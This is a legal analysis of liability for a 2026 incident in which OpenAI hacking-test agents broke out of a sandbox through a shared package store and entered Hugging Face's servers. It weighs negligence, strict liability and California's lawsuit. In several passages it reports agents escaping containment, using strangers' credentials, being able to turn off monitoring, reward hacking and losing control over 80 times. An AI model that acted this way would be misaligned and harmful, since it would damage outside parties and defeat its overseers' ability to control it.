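The first is a wider duty of care. Developers would have to take care not to create and release agents whose behavior would be an intentional tort or a crime if a person did it. Courts would then compensate some financial and emotional harm that they now mostly ignore. Ramakrishnan imagines a famous stock trader whose trained parrot escapes and says intelligent-sounding things about the markets. The trader owes nothing to someone who buys shares on its advice and loses money. Under existing doctrine, a developer whose AI sales agent defrauds a customer is in much the same position as the trader, even if the developer was careless.

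Ramakrishnan defends the new duty partly on the ground that many developers have already promised governments that they will guard against such behavior. He thinks a general duty to prevent financial loss would be far too broad, because a programming teacher could be sued whenever a former student committed fraud.

Breaking into another company's servers is a crime when a person does it, so the wider duty could cover what Hugging Face spent on its investigation, even if a court decided that the loss was purely economic. The judge would still have to decide whether the duty extends to Hugging Face's customers. Ramakrishnan's wording poses a small problem, because he mostly describes a duty about releasing agents and OpenAI never released its research model. But his reasoning also applies to a developer that loses control of a model, a case he mentions.

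Ramakrishnan's other proposal would let a plaintiff take the case to a jury without further evidence of breach if the model clearly malfunctioned. The jury could still decide that the developer had been careful. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been. Ramakrishnan suggests several ways to define a malfunction: behavior that would be a crime or intentional tort if a human did it, behavior that violates society's clear safety expectations, or behavior that goes against the developer's specific intentions. The attack on Hugging Face arguably fits all of these definitions.

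Suppose a more careful laboratory gives each agent its own package store, launches agents in small batches and has staff watch them. One agent finds an unknown flaw in the software that runs its sandbox, gets out and enters a stranger's server before anyone can stop it. Under the malfunction rule, the victim's case reaches a jury, even though the malfunction may be weak evidence that the laboratory was careless.

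Ramakrishnan argues that an egregious malfunction suggests the developer either skipped a check that would have revealed the risk or knew about the risk and released the model anyway. This is persuasive for a chatbot on sale to the public, but less so for a capability test, which is itself one of the checks. The failure in this example was also in the sandbox, and an unknown flaw there is weak evidence of carelessness. The laboratory could show the jury its records and would probably win even if it had the burden of proof, in which case the victim would get nothing.

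The malfunction rule therefore helps victims who cannot find out what happened inside a laboratory, but it does not help them if the laboratory was careful. It would have more effect in a case like the July attack, because OpenAI would have a strong incentive to explain why thousands of agents shared a package store and why staff let the June run continue. Hugging Face could get to trial without uncovering those facts itself.

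One drawback is that plaintiffs might investigate less. Negligence lawsuits often reveal a company's internal decisions because plaintiffs need that evidence to win. Ramakrishnan replies that plaintiffs would still look for it to get punitive damages, and that it is unfair to make an injured person pay for an investigation just because the public might learn something.

### Rocket companies that had to pay anyway

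The Smiths did get a new trial. The Court of Appeal held that Lockheed's test was "ultrahazardous", so Lockheed would be strictly liable for the damage however careful it had been. An activity was ultrahazardous if it necessarily involved a risk of serious harm that even "the utmost care" could not eliminate, and if it was not in common use. Lockheed had acquired 9,100 acres for its tests and had told the Smiths, "We have to have your land before we can test." The court took this as evidence that the company recognized the danger. It also thought that a business working for profit could bear the loss better than an innocent neighbor. Even under strict liability, the Smiths still had to prove that the test had damaged the well.

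The court relied on the New Jersey Supreme Court's decision in *Berg v. Reaction Motors Division* (1962). Reaction Motors was developing the engine for the X-15, an experimental supersonic aircraft, and one of its test stands was about 3,500 feet from the center of a village. Residents saw cracks open in their walls during the tests. After they complained, the company hired consultants, restricted its testing hours for several months and built a miniature noise suppressor, but kept testing. The trial judge dismissed the residents' negligence claims, but the jury awarded them $25,605 for repairs and $75,000 in punitive damages on other grounds.

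The Supreme Court of New Jersey upheld the award for repairs. It was willing to assume that Reaction Motors had been very careful and that the tests were of great public value, but said that a business should pay for such damage as an operating expense. It struck out the punitive damages because the company had tried in good faith to reduce the harm.

*Berg* is useful for thinking about capability tests because it separates whether to run a test from who pays for the damage. The importance of the X-15 was a good reason to let the tests continue, but it did not justify making the villagers pay for their own repairs. Likewise, the public may benefit when OpenAI measures how well its models hack, but that does not explain why Hugging Face should bear the cost.

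### Is a hacking test abnormally dangerous?

Lawyers now usually call such activities "abnormally dangerous". The Restatement (Second) of Torts lists six factors for identifying them, which California judges use. The table applies these factors to Lockheed's test and to a test of hacking agents, although the court in *Smith* used the older, simpler definition.

| Factor | Lockheed's rocket test | A test of hacking agents |
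|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Yes, with a neighbor so close | Depends on the agents and the sandbox |
| Harm likely to be great | A ruined water supply | Limited so far, but potentially very great |
| Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | Yes, because the ground will shake | Disputed |
| Not in common use | Yes | Yes, for now |
| Unsuitable location | Arguably, next to a ranch | Arguably, if the test has any route to the internet |
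| Danger outweighs value to the community | Doubtful, for a military research project | Doubtful, because tests inform decisions about safeguards |

The Restatement (Third) reduces the test to two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use.

So foreseeability still matters under strict liability, but the question is more general. In an earlier California case, *Houghton v. Loma Prieta Lumber Co.*, a contractor building a road through remote mountains blew up a tree trunk with dynamite, and a flying rock killed a man nearby. The Court of Appeal distinguished that case because the contractor had no reason to expect anyone there, whereas Lockheed knew about the ranch. A court would similarly ask whether OpenAI could foresee that hacking tests endanger other people's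 computers. It would matter much less whether OpenAI could have foreseen the particular flaw in the package store.

Under strict liability, some precautions also become evidence against the defendant. Lockheed's 9,100 acres helped the Smiths' case, and a claimant could use OpenAI's sandbox in the same way.

A week after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack, Porcaro's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) argued that advanced AI creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. If developers were strictly liable, judges and juries would not have to interpret the latest research to decide what counted as reasonable care, and developers would have a stronger incentive to improve their safeguards. Porcaro suggests that a victim might recover the whole loss from either the company hosting a model or the company using it. He concedes that courts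 have traditionally applied strict liability of this kind to physical harm, not stolen data, but thinks they could extend it or that state legislatures could act.

The case for strict liability depends on the risk that remains after a developer has adopted reasonable safeguards, so Porcaro's main example, the July attack, fits the argument poorly. He calls it a perfect example because OpenAI tested an advanced model with few safeguards. But if separate package stores and someone watching the agents would have prevented the intrusion, ordinary negligence already covers it. A break-out from a laboratory that had taken those precautions would be much better evidence for Porcaro's view.

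The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. He says that training and deploying frontier models are clearly not in common use because they need so much computing power, so he considers the key issue to be how much risk remains despite reasonable care. In a manuscript dated 8 July 2026, the day OpenAI's agents got out, Weil argues that negligence has "no purchase" on dangers that current science cannot predict or prevent, because a court cannot identify a precaution the developer should have taken.

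Ramakrishnan disagrees, pointing out that a court can find it negligent to do something at all. He quotes Lord Reid's remark in a 1951 case that if cricket cannot be played on a ground without substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all". By that reasoning, if no available sandbox could hold a model, testing it would be careless unless the developer had a very good reason. This answers much of Weil's objection, but not all of it. A developer with a good enough reason would not be negligent, so the stranger whose servers the agents entered would be compensated only under strict liability.

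Ramakrishnan also expects dangerous abilities to spread to many developers, which would make it harder to call the activity uncommon. In California that could take a while, because a few dozen laboratories would probably not be enough. According to the legal research service Trellis, an activity is in common use there if "the great mass of mankind" or many people in the community customarily carry it on.

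Even so, the law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its developers under current law. *Berg* shows that usefulness does not have to be decisive, but judges have a lot of discretion. *Just Strict Liability*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, warns that once strict liability becomes a policy tool, judges and legislators can call an activity they favor "ordinarily dangerous" and in effect subsidize it with a lenient negligence rule.

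### Problems with making every developer pay

Developers need to know clearly which activities a strict liability rule covers. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* points out that AI can be hard to distinguish from ordinary software. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw a principled line between a model that carries out whole cyberattacks and one that finds weaknesses in complicated code. A rule limited to hacking tests with the safeguards off would be clearer, but it would not have covered OpenAI's early trouble in May, which began with routine tasks.

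Careful developers would also pay. This seems unfair to them, but it need not weaken their incentive to be careful. Take the earlier two-week pause, which costs $3 million and cuts the chance of a $20 million intrusion from 25% to 5%. Assume that victims always sue and recover in full:

- Under negligence, a developer that pauses pays only the $3 million. One that skips the pause expects to pay $5 million in damages.
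- Under strict liability, a developer that pauses pays $3 million plus expected damages of $1 million. One that skips it still expects to pay $5 million.

A developer that cares only about money should pause under either rule. The remaining $1 million of risk falls on the victim under negligence and on the developer under strict liability.

That million can also lead a developer to cancel a useful test. Suppose the test is worth $3.5 million to the developer before subtracting the cost of the pause. Under negligence, the developer expects to gain $500,000 and runs the test. Under strict liability, it expects to lose $500,000 and cancels. Canceling would be right if only the developer benefited, because the test would cost more than it was worth. But if the results would have helped protect millions of users, the public loses a test that was worth running.

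To address this kind of problem, Weil proposes subsidizing AI work that benefits the public while keeping strict liability for harm. Ramakrishnan objects that a general subsidy would not stop developers from suppressing particular useful abilities that could expose them to claims, and that nobody could administer a subsidy precise enough to fix that. His objection is strong for products with countless uses but weaker for hacking tests, which are relatively few and easy to identify, so a government could plausibly pay part of their cost.

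The biggest losses raise a different problem, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a possible catastrophe that would cost $200 billion. The developer can choose one of three safety programs costing $10 million, $50 million and $200 million, which leave a 1%, 0.5% and 0.1% chance of the catastrophe, respectively. The table shows each program's cost plus the damages the developer can expect to pay, assuming it can lose at most $5 billion.

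| Safety program | Strict liability | Negligence, if the court requires at least the $50 million program | Negligence, if the court requires the $200 million program |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| $50 million | $75 million | $50 million | $75 million |
| $200 million | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, a purely self-interested developer will choose the $10 million program. Under negligence, it will choose the $50 million program if that is enough to avoid liability. This supports Ramakrishnan's claim that negligence gives better incentives when a company might go bankrupt. But if the court requires the $200 million program, the developer does best to buy the $10 million program and risk liability. The $200 million program would be well worth it for society, since it costs $190 million more than the $10 million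 program but prevents an additional $1.8 billion in expected losses. On Ramakrishnan's figures, neither rule would make the developer buy it.

Weil also has a proposal for this problem, which AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) describes as letting people sue AI companies over disasters that were "nearly catastrophic". This is attractive because a company can still pay after a near miss. Suppose an intrusion cost its victim $5 million but had a 1% chance of becoming the $200 billion catastrophe. A court that charged the developer for that risk would add $2 billion to the damages, which a company with $5 billion could pay.

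Existing law on punitive damages is an obstacle. A careful developer would not owe them, and the constitutional limit would usually keep them far below $2 billion for a loss this small. A legislature would probably have to create a new kind of payment, and someone would have to estimate how close the near miss came to catastrophe.

### Models that were never for sale

Product liability can also make a company pay without proof of carelessness, but it generally applies only to companies that sell or distribute a defective product. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. A California trial court ruled in 2023 that social media platforms were not products, but in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a claim proceed on the basis that Character.AI's chatbot was one.

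Even if every AI model were a product, the research model behind most of the July attack would fall outside product liability, because OpenAI had neither sold nor distributed it. Ramakrishnan lists internal use as one of several such gaps. Another is giving an unreleased model to a trusted outsider for testing, so product liability still would not apply if a developer moved a dangerous test to an outside evaluator. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, but the copies in OpenAI's test were for its own use and ran without their hacking filters. A claimant would have to argue that the version on sale had the same defect, and that the defect in that version caused the intrusion.

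The European Union's new product liability directive expressly covers software and applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Axios reports that it will make it easier for people to get compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software. The directive comes too late for the July attack, and a model that a company only tests in its own laboratory may never count as on the market or in service. It also compensates only individuals, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it. If an escaped agent deleted someone's family photographs, that person might have a claim, but would have to persuade a court that the developer's test had put the model into service in the EU.

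## California's suit against OpenAI and other official action

Negligence, strict liability and product liability claims all require an injured party willing to sue, and Hugging Face has not sued. California sued in San Francisco Superior Court under two laws that let the government act for the public without waiting for the victim to sue.

California is suing the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the business it controls. The suit also names "Does 1-100", placeholders that let the state add other people or companies later. One claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The other is for public nuisance, which means interfering with the health, comfort or property of a whole community.

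The state mainly wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works. Smalley reports that the state also wants civil penalties and the return of money that people and organizations lost. According to the Associated Press, it wants OpenAI to give up profits from its allegedly risky practices too. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, says the state is also seeking damages, but the complaint's title lists only abatement (ending the nuisance), an injunction, civil penalties and "other equitable relief".

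### The state's argument that the attack was foreseeable

The Attorney General of California makes the core of the argument in a few sentences. Set out as premises, it runs:

1. OpenAI knew that its models could find new weaknesses and carry out cyberattacks by themselves.
2. It knew that they behave unpredictably and often act destructively or deceptively to complete a task.
3. It removed or left out safeguards that its public products have.
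4. It ran the models in a test environment that they could break out of.
5. In the preceding weeks there were signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources, and OpenAI ignored or missed them.
6. It continued without proper oversight.
7. An attack on an outside company was therefore foreseeable.

OpenAI's own publications support much of this:

| Premise | What OpenAI's account supports | What is still only alleged, or in dispute |
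|---|---|---|
| 1. Hacking ability | OpenAI had treated its leading models as High for hacking since February | Very little |
| 2. Unpredictable behavior | OpenAI says all current frontier language models hack their rewards | Whether OpenAI expected destructive behavior before July |
| 3. Missing safeguards | OpenAI turned its filters off and gave the models simpler instructions than its products have | Whether the need to measure full ability justified this |
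| 4. Weak environment | Agents got out through the package store | OpenAI says it had tested the sandbox and did not know of the flaws |
| 5. Earlier signs | Agents used strangers' credentials in May, and responders traced an alert to the hacking test in June | Who knew what. OpenAI says the significance was not apparent |
| 6. Poor oversight | OpenAI did not run its software for reading agents' reasoning on these tests | Whether the alerts and on-call staff it did have were adequate |
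| 7. Foreseeable attack | Nothing directly | OpenAI blames a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" |

The two sides mostly disagree about what OpenAI knew and what it should have concluded, not about what happened. The complaint accuses OpenAI of testing "models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed and exploitable testing environment". This alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, but not necessarily that it knew the environment was flawed.

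Bonta has since written, in a newsletter on 22 November, that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). This is a more serious accusation than the complaint's "ignored or missed", because a company can only disregard a red flag it has seen. The state would need internal records to prove the accusation.

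Without the earlier signs, the argument's other premises show that a break-out was foreseeable, but not necessarily that agents would then attack a third party. The agents' activity on Hugging Face in May supplies the missing evidence, but if nobody at OpenAI noticed it at the time, the state will have to rely on constructive knowledge.

### Broken policies, misleading assurances and 80 losses of control

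The state also alleges that OpenAI violated its own safety policies and continued despite evidence that its sandboxes were too weak. It blames a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. Such a culture is hard to prove and isn't illegal by itself, but violating a safety policy might be. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, and OpenAI has also made commitments directly to the state. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that when Bonta's office cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025, it signed a binding agreement that included security commitments, such as an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. A company can argue, as Wal-Mart did, that its own manual required more than reasonable care, but that argument does little to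 excuse breaking an agreement with the Attorney General.

The state alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by saying that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes. It also says OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Those warnings help the state prove foreseeability, but OpenAI could use them to argue that it never hid the danger. The state would probably answer that a company can be honest about a danger and still mislead people about how well it controls that danger.

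The state says OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. The state also says that since July, OpenAI and others have found similar attacks on code databases, informational websites and foreign government databases that hold health information. An agent that moves around OpenAI's own network and one that enters a government database could both count as a "loss of control", so it is hard to judge severity from the number alone. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri says most of the cases the company has identified were of low severity, with little or no impact, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

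Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September as part of an investigation into incidents involving the company's models, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The state complains that it cannot check what happened because OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The dispute over records has no direct bearing on how careful OpenAI was in July, but the state sued less than seven weeks after announcing that subpoena, apparently with few internal records. It makes its allegations "based on information and belief", which means it may not yet have firsthand evidence for all of them. The lawsuit gives the state another way to demand the records.

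### OpenAI's response

OpenAI has responded to the suit through the press. Pusateri says the company has made "an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address misaligned model activity" since July. According to a list Smalley quotes, OpenAI has published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organizations, strengthened safeguards across its research systems, and set up a framework for finding and disclosing more incidents. The company says it has been open and responsive with Bonta's office and wants to keep working with it on safety standards for the whole industry. It also says the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

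OpenAI has a point that the suit could lead other companies to publish less. Much of the evidence against it comes from its own report, which no law had required it to publish in such detail. Bonta could reply that the published account does not replace the documents he asked for.

The objection that OpenAI was singled out is a weaker defense. Prosecutors and regulators regularly pursue one company at a time, and a driver cannot avoid a speeding fine because others were speeding too. Still, an order against OpenAI alone would not restrict similar tests elsewhere, which is a good argument for a general rule.

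The improvements since July could matter more here than in a negligence case. A negligence suit seeks money for a past loss, while California judges generally grant an injunction only if the conduct is continuing or likely to happen again. OpenAI can argue that it has already fixed the problem. The state can point to the later incidents and to OpenAI's October disclosure that its agents could turn off monitoring.

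As far as is publicly known, neither side had won a ruling by early December. A defendant in a California civil case normally has 30 days after receiving the complaint to respond, and the parties often agree to extend the deadline.

### What the state must prove under the Unfair Competition Law

A practice breaks the Unfair Competition Law if it is unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public. Any one of these is enough.

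An unlawful practice is one that breaks some other law. The state could invoke California's computer-crime statute, but that statute requires knowing conduct. It could also rely on public nuisance, but then this part of the claim would succeed or fail with the nuisance claim.

Courts in consumer cases have used several tests to decide whether a practice is "unfair". One weighs the harm the practice does against its usefulness and the company's reasons for it. That is close to asking whether a reasonable company would have taken more precautions, so the evidence about package stores, monitoring and alarms would matter here much as it does in negligence.

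For a deception claim, by contrast, the state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead people. It does not have to show that OpenAI meant to mislead them, that anyone relied on the statements, or that the attack was foreseeable. If OpenAI told the public that it closely monitored its tests and it did not, the statement would have been misleading even if no agent had ever escaped. The exact wording matters because OpenAI did run its monitoring software on many training runs, so it might be able to defend the statement "we monitor our models" but could not defend "we monitor every test."

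*Kasky v. Nike* (2002) makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that the First Amendment protects its statements about safety. Nike had used press releases and letters to defend working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The Supreme Court of California held that a company's factual statements about its own operations are commercial speech when made to promote sales. The law can punish commercial speech that is false or misleading.

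The table compares the two claims with an ordinary negligence suit.

| | Negligence | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sue? | The injured party | The state, or a private party that lost money or property | The state, or a private party with a special injury |
| What conduct? | A lack of reasonable care | An unlawful, unfair or deceptive practice | Creating, or helping to create, a substantial and unreasonable interference with the public |
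| Must harm have happened? | Yes | Not if the state sues | A hazard to the public can be enough |
| Where does foreseeability matter? | Duty, breach and proximate cause | Mostly in deciding whether a practice is unfair | In deciding whether the defendant knew of the hazard and acted unreasonably |
| Main remedy | Compensation | An order, returned money and penalties | An order to remove the hazard, or to pay for removing it |

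A judge would probably decide both claims. In *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020), the Supreme Court of California held that companies have no right to a jury when the government sues them under the Unfair Competition Law, even when it seeks penalties. Judges also decide requests for abatement. Having a judge decide removes some of the uncertainty about how jurors would view the attack in hindsight, though hindsight can also affect judges.

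The penalty of up to $2,500 per violation sounds trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, but it depends on what counts as a violation:

- 80 losses of control: $200,000
- 700 agents in the July attack: $1.75 million
- 17,600 actions by those agents: $44 million

Those are maximums for each defendant, and OpenAI would dispute every way of counting. The deception claim could cost OpenAI far more than the attack itself, because a company may make the same misleading statement to a great many people. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), the California Court of Appeal upheld penalties of about $302 million for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at only $1,250 for each violation, but there were more than 240,000 violations.

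Hugging Face is unlikely to receive much of any money California recovers. Penalties go to the government, and restitution under this law generally covers only what the defendant took from someone. Hugging Face spent its money on its own staff and systems, so OpenAI has nothing to return to it. A ChatGPT subscriber who paid because of a misleading promise has a somewhat better argument. The limit on restitution applies less strictly to the state's request for profits, because California now lets its Attorney General seek profits that a private plaintiff could not.

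### Does public nuisance fit?

Traditional public nuisances include blocked roads and foul smoke. California's Civil Code defines a nuisance broadly, to include anything that is "injurious to health" or obstructs the free use of property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at the same time. The interference must also be substantial and unreasonable, so a judge weighs the harm against the social value of the activity.

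In the leading modern case, ten California cities and counties sued manufacturers that had promoted lead paint for home interiors decades earlier. The trial judge ordered ConAgra, NL Industries and Sherwin-Williams to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for finding and removing the paint. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Co.* (2017), the California Court of Appeal upheld most of the ruling but limited it to homes built before 1951, because there was too little evidence of such promotion after 1950. The companies settled in 2019 for $305 million, 19 years after the case began.

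The decision helps California in one important way, because the fund covered homes where no child had yet been poisoned. The governments did not have to wait for each injury. California makes a similar argument about OpenAI when it says that people who use connected computers should not have to pay to protect themselves from "unsafe experiments".

OpenAI's tests also fit the traditional idea of a nuisance better than lead paint does, because OpenAI runs them on its own systems, like a factory that controls its chimney, and a judge can order it to stop or change them. The paint companies had sold their product long ago and did not control the homes.

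But the lead-paint case set a demanding standard for knowledge. The companies were liable because they had promoted the paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous there. The court considered this much worse than selling a defective product or failing to warn about one. California would therefore have to show that OpenAI knew its tests endangered outsiders, not only that its models were good hackers. The alert of 27 June is useful evidence, but OpenAI will say that its staff saw a problem inside its own network. California could argue that negligence can also be the basis of a nuisance claim, so someone who runs a dangerous activity can be liable with less knowledge than someone who merely promoted a product.

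The harder problem for California may be showing that a "considerable number" of people are affected. The known July victim was one company, based in New York, and the agents did not tamper with the public models that many people download. Bot Mutiny reports that Bonta, at the press conference, said agents could hack the power grid and medical and financial institutions. Such attacks would affect enough people, but they have not happened. A house with lead paint is dangerous today, whereas a future break-out depends on OpenAI's next model and next sandbox. The most important question is therefore how many of the 80 incidents reached outsiders. If many did, California can describe a continuing hazard. If nearly all stayed inside OpenAI, California would have to rely on one serious attack, a few smaller ones and a prediction of future attacks.

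Other public-nuisance cases have failed on causation. In the *Firearm Cases* (2005), California cities and counties sued gun companies for public nuisance and unfair competition. They lost in the Court of Appeal because they could not connect the companies' sales practices to criminals getting guns. In 2021, a judge in Orange County ruled for several opioid manufacturers, partly because the governments suing them had not shown that misleading marketing led to medically inappropriate prescriptions. OpenAI is in a worse position than these defendants because no independent party, such as a doctor or gun dealer, came between its test and Hugging Face's servers.

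A 2022 ruling against the pharmacy chain Walgreens is a closer comparison. Charles Breyer, a federal judge, found that its pharmacies had contributed to San Francisco's opioid epidemic by filling suspicious prescriptions without checking them properly. Walgreens had its own warning signs and staff to act on them, and California says the same about OpenAI. But the pharmacies' failures lasted 15 years and affected a whole city.

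OpenAI will also point to the value of testing, but California is not asking a judge to decide whether hacking tests should exist. OpenAI also cannot say that the law authorized its test, because California law exempts an activity from nuisance claims only if a statute expressly authorizes it, and SB 53 does not expressly authorize the test.

On the public evidence, the nuisance claim looks weaker than the deception claim. A court could accept it without extending the law very far, but only if it treats the danger to the public as already present. The deception claim requires less, if the state can identify specific untrue statements.

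Even an uncertain case can produce a settlement. After the Porter Ranch gas leak, local businesses recovered nothing for their lost income, but state and local governments that sued over the leak settled for $119.5 million in 2018.

### Other states

A coalition of 15 states, not including California, has written to OpenAI. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the states told the company to preserve its records, protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct, and stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it can show that the testing is safe.

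The letter is not a court order, so OpenAI can keep testing. The demand about records is significant because a company that destroys documents after such a warning will have trouble calling the destruction routine. The states also say OpenAI may have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws. Pennsylvania's announcement wrongly says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, since the research model was never on sale. The mistake matters because consumer law applies more easily to a product on the market than to an internal test.

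Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, before the attack. That case is about ChatGPT's alleged harm to users, and its ten counts include negligence, gross negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Altman personally liable, whereas California has not sued him but could add him later.

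Over the summer the case was before Aileen Cannon, a federal judge, while OpenAI fought to keep it away from a state jury, according to AInauten's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. Florida later asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models until an outside body had approved its safeguards, according to 정 (2026), *美, 해킹 등 AI 사고 소송 활발...사전 예측 여부 관건*. This would go much further than pausing one kind of test. It would also stop work unrelated to hacking, so Florida would need evidence that narrower restrictions would not be enough.

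Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states filed separately but share lawyers and large passages of text. Those suits also concern ChatGPT's effect on its users. In chatbot cases, AI companies have argued that the First Amendment protects a model's answers, or that federal law shields them as online platforms. Neither defense fits an agent that enters someone's server, because the harm comes from the agent's actions, not from anything a reader learned or believed.

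### Nonprofits, the federal government and Congress

The suit by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology uses the Unfair Competition Law to enforce California's computer-crime statute. The group must therefore prove a loss of its own and show knowing conduct, which the statute requires. The state can avoid both requirements. No ruling in the group's case had become public by early December.

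Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, is also one of the lawyers in a much broader case. On 12 November four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies in the same San Francisco court. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the July attack and reports of later incidents, including a false tip to the Philadelphia police and unauthorized access to an Australian government health database.

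The nonprofits want a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). No defendant had responded by the time of that report, on 13 November. OpenAI at least can't complain of being singled out in this case, since the suit also names other developers. But a judge who would readily order a company to repair its sandbox may be very reluctant to halt development across an industry, and may think legislators should make that decision.

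As of mid-November, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories over the dangers their technology poses to consumers' digital security. Federal consumer-protection law lets the FTC act against a practice that is likely to cause consumers substantial injury if they cannot reasonably avoid the injury and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. People whose data sits on a platform that a stray AI agent enters could hardly have avoided the injury, but the FTC would have to show that it was substantial.

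The FTC has had trouble turning such a finding into an enforceable order. After the medical laboratory LabMD exposed patients' records, the agency ordered it to set up a "reasonably designed" security program. A federal appeals court threw the order out in 2018 because it did not specify what the company had to do or stop doing. California could have the same problem if it asks a judge to make OpenAI test its models "safely". An order would be much easier to enforce if it required separate package stores, a person with authority to stop a run, and an outside check before a restart, though such an order might be out of date within a year.

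Congress could settle some of these questions for the whole country. OpenAI and Anthropic supported a comprehensive AI bill, but it had not passed by mid-November, according to Barmann. If a federal law overrides state rules on AI development, its wording could decide whether cases like California's survive. Laws against deception are usually harder to override than rules written specifically for AI, which may be another reason for the state to press its deception claim.
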